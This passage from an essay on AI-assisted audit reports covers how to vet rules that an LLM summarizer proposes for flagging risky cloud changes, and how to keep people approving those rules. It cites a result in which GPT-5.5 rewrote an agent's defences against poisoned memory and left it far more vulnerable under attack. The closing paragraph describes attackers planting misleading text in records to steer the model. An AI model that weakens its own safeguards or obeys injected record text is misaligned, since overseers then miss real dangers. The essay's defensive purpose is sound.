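If the summarizer reports the cut in backup retention and proposes a rule that tags every "ModifyDBInstance", someone should confirm the finding before the rule is adopted. A person can do this by reading the record. Yang tested a less laborious check on a related store, which keeps the model's past verdicts as examples for later decisions. Only 70% of the stored verdicts were correct, and using them raised accuracy on 98 difficult actions only from 70% to 72%. For one type of action, accuracy fell from 81% to 78% because the model was using its own past mistakes as examples.

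When Yang stored a verdict only if two models agreed on it, 97% of the stored verdicts were correct and accuracy rose to 84%. That is higher than the 79% he got with examples known to be correct, so differences of a few points in this test probably mean little. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. Agreement between models is a reasonable filter for proposals, but it can't replace a person's review of a rule that will run every night.

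The engineer should next check how many lines the rule would have added to past reports. In the invented run, the proposed rule would tag all 186 changes to database settings, while a rule that tags only a new retention period of 0 would add one line. The engineer should replay the rule on difficult nights as well as quiet ones, because a test on ordinary work alone can miss problems. In one result from Ruan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rewrote the defences against poisoned memory, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But under attack it completed only 7.2% of its tasks, compared with 57.8% without the new defences.

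The rule also has to catch cases other than the ones used to write it. To test this, an engineer could cut retention to 0 on another database, through another account, and from 35 days instead of 7. A rule that matches only the original database's name or the text "7 to 0" would miss this change.

Then the engineer reruns every earlier test change to check that it still gets its tag. This matters most when a model proposes to narrow or delete a rule, because readers can't notice what a bad deletion leaves out, though they can see the needless lines that a bad addition produces. Companies can therefore accept additions fairly easily and demand much stronger evidence for removals.

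Finally, a named person approves the rule. In Wang and colleagues' proposal for ClawSentry, an outside program could write and test new rules, but only versions approved by the operator would take effect. Claude Code has a simpler version. It can draft entries for the classifier from a user's recent sessions, and the user can accept or reject the draft only as a whole. Approving must-report rules one at a time is safer, since a useful batch could contain one bad exemption. Claude Code also has a command that asks a model to point out custom entries that are ambiguous or likely to cause false alarms, which could help the approver.

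When the summarizer proposes the rules, even a careful process covers only the dangers the summarizer detects. If it never flags a shortened retention period as dangerous, it will never propose a rule for reporting that change. Rules for the changes it misses have to come from past incidents and reviews of the cloud host's catalogue.

Using a model's findings to write rules also biases the coverage estimate based on the overlap between the two. The rules and the model will agree more often, so the rules will appear to have higher recall than they do. A company should then compare the rules with a detector that wasn't used to write them.

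### Objections from both sides

Those who favour a model's judgment object that a minimum set by rules gives readers false assurance. The invented report ended with a statement that all 40 tagged changes were printed and none were missing. A tired reader could conclude that nothing dangerous was left out, although the report omitted the cut in retention. None of the studies of combined systems described here tested how readers interpret such a statement. The report can at least include the rules' test results and a warning, for example, "The rules caught 31 of 50 dangerous changes in their last test. This list may be incomplete."

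On 189 unfamiliar actions, AgentTrust's combination of rules and a model got about 78% of verdicts right, while the model alone got about 85%, because the rules flagged so many harmless actions. For unfamiliar traffic, Yang therefore lets the model lead and treats the rules as advice. But accuracy weights a needless line and a missed danger equally, and in a report the missed danger is worse. Demoting the rules would also give up the guarantee that changes matching a rule are reported, and a program would first have to recognize which work is unfamiliar. It is better to find the few rules that cause most of the false alarms and have somebody narrow them.

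People who favour fixed rules object that nobody can audit the model's additions. The same log might produce different additions tomorrow, and reading the model's instructions won't reveal which. The company can fix much of this by storing the model's version and instructions, and by giving each addition the record's identifier, a line printed from the template and a one-sentence reason, so that a reader can check it against the log. Readers can't check omissions this way, because the model gives no reason for a change it ignored. The add-only approach accepts this weakness but leaves the selection of the most important changes to fixed rules.

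An attacker might also influence the model through text in the records, such as a misleading name for a storage bucket. If the model can only add flags, the attacker can make it flag nothing extra or flag hundreds of harmless changes, but can't make it remove a tag set by the rules. To keep the model's additions from obscuring the tagged changes, the report should print the additions in a separate, capped list after the must-report list.
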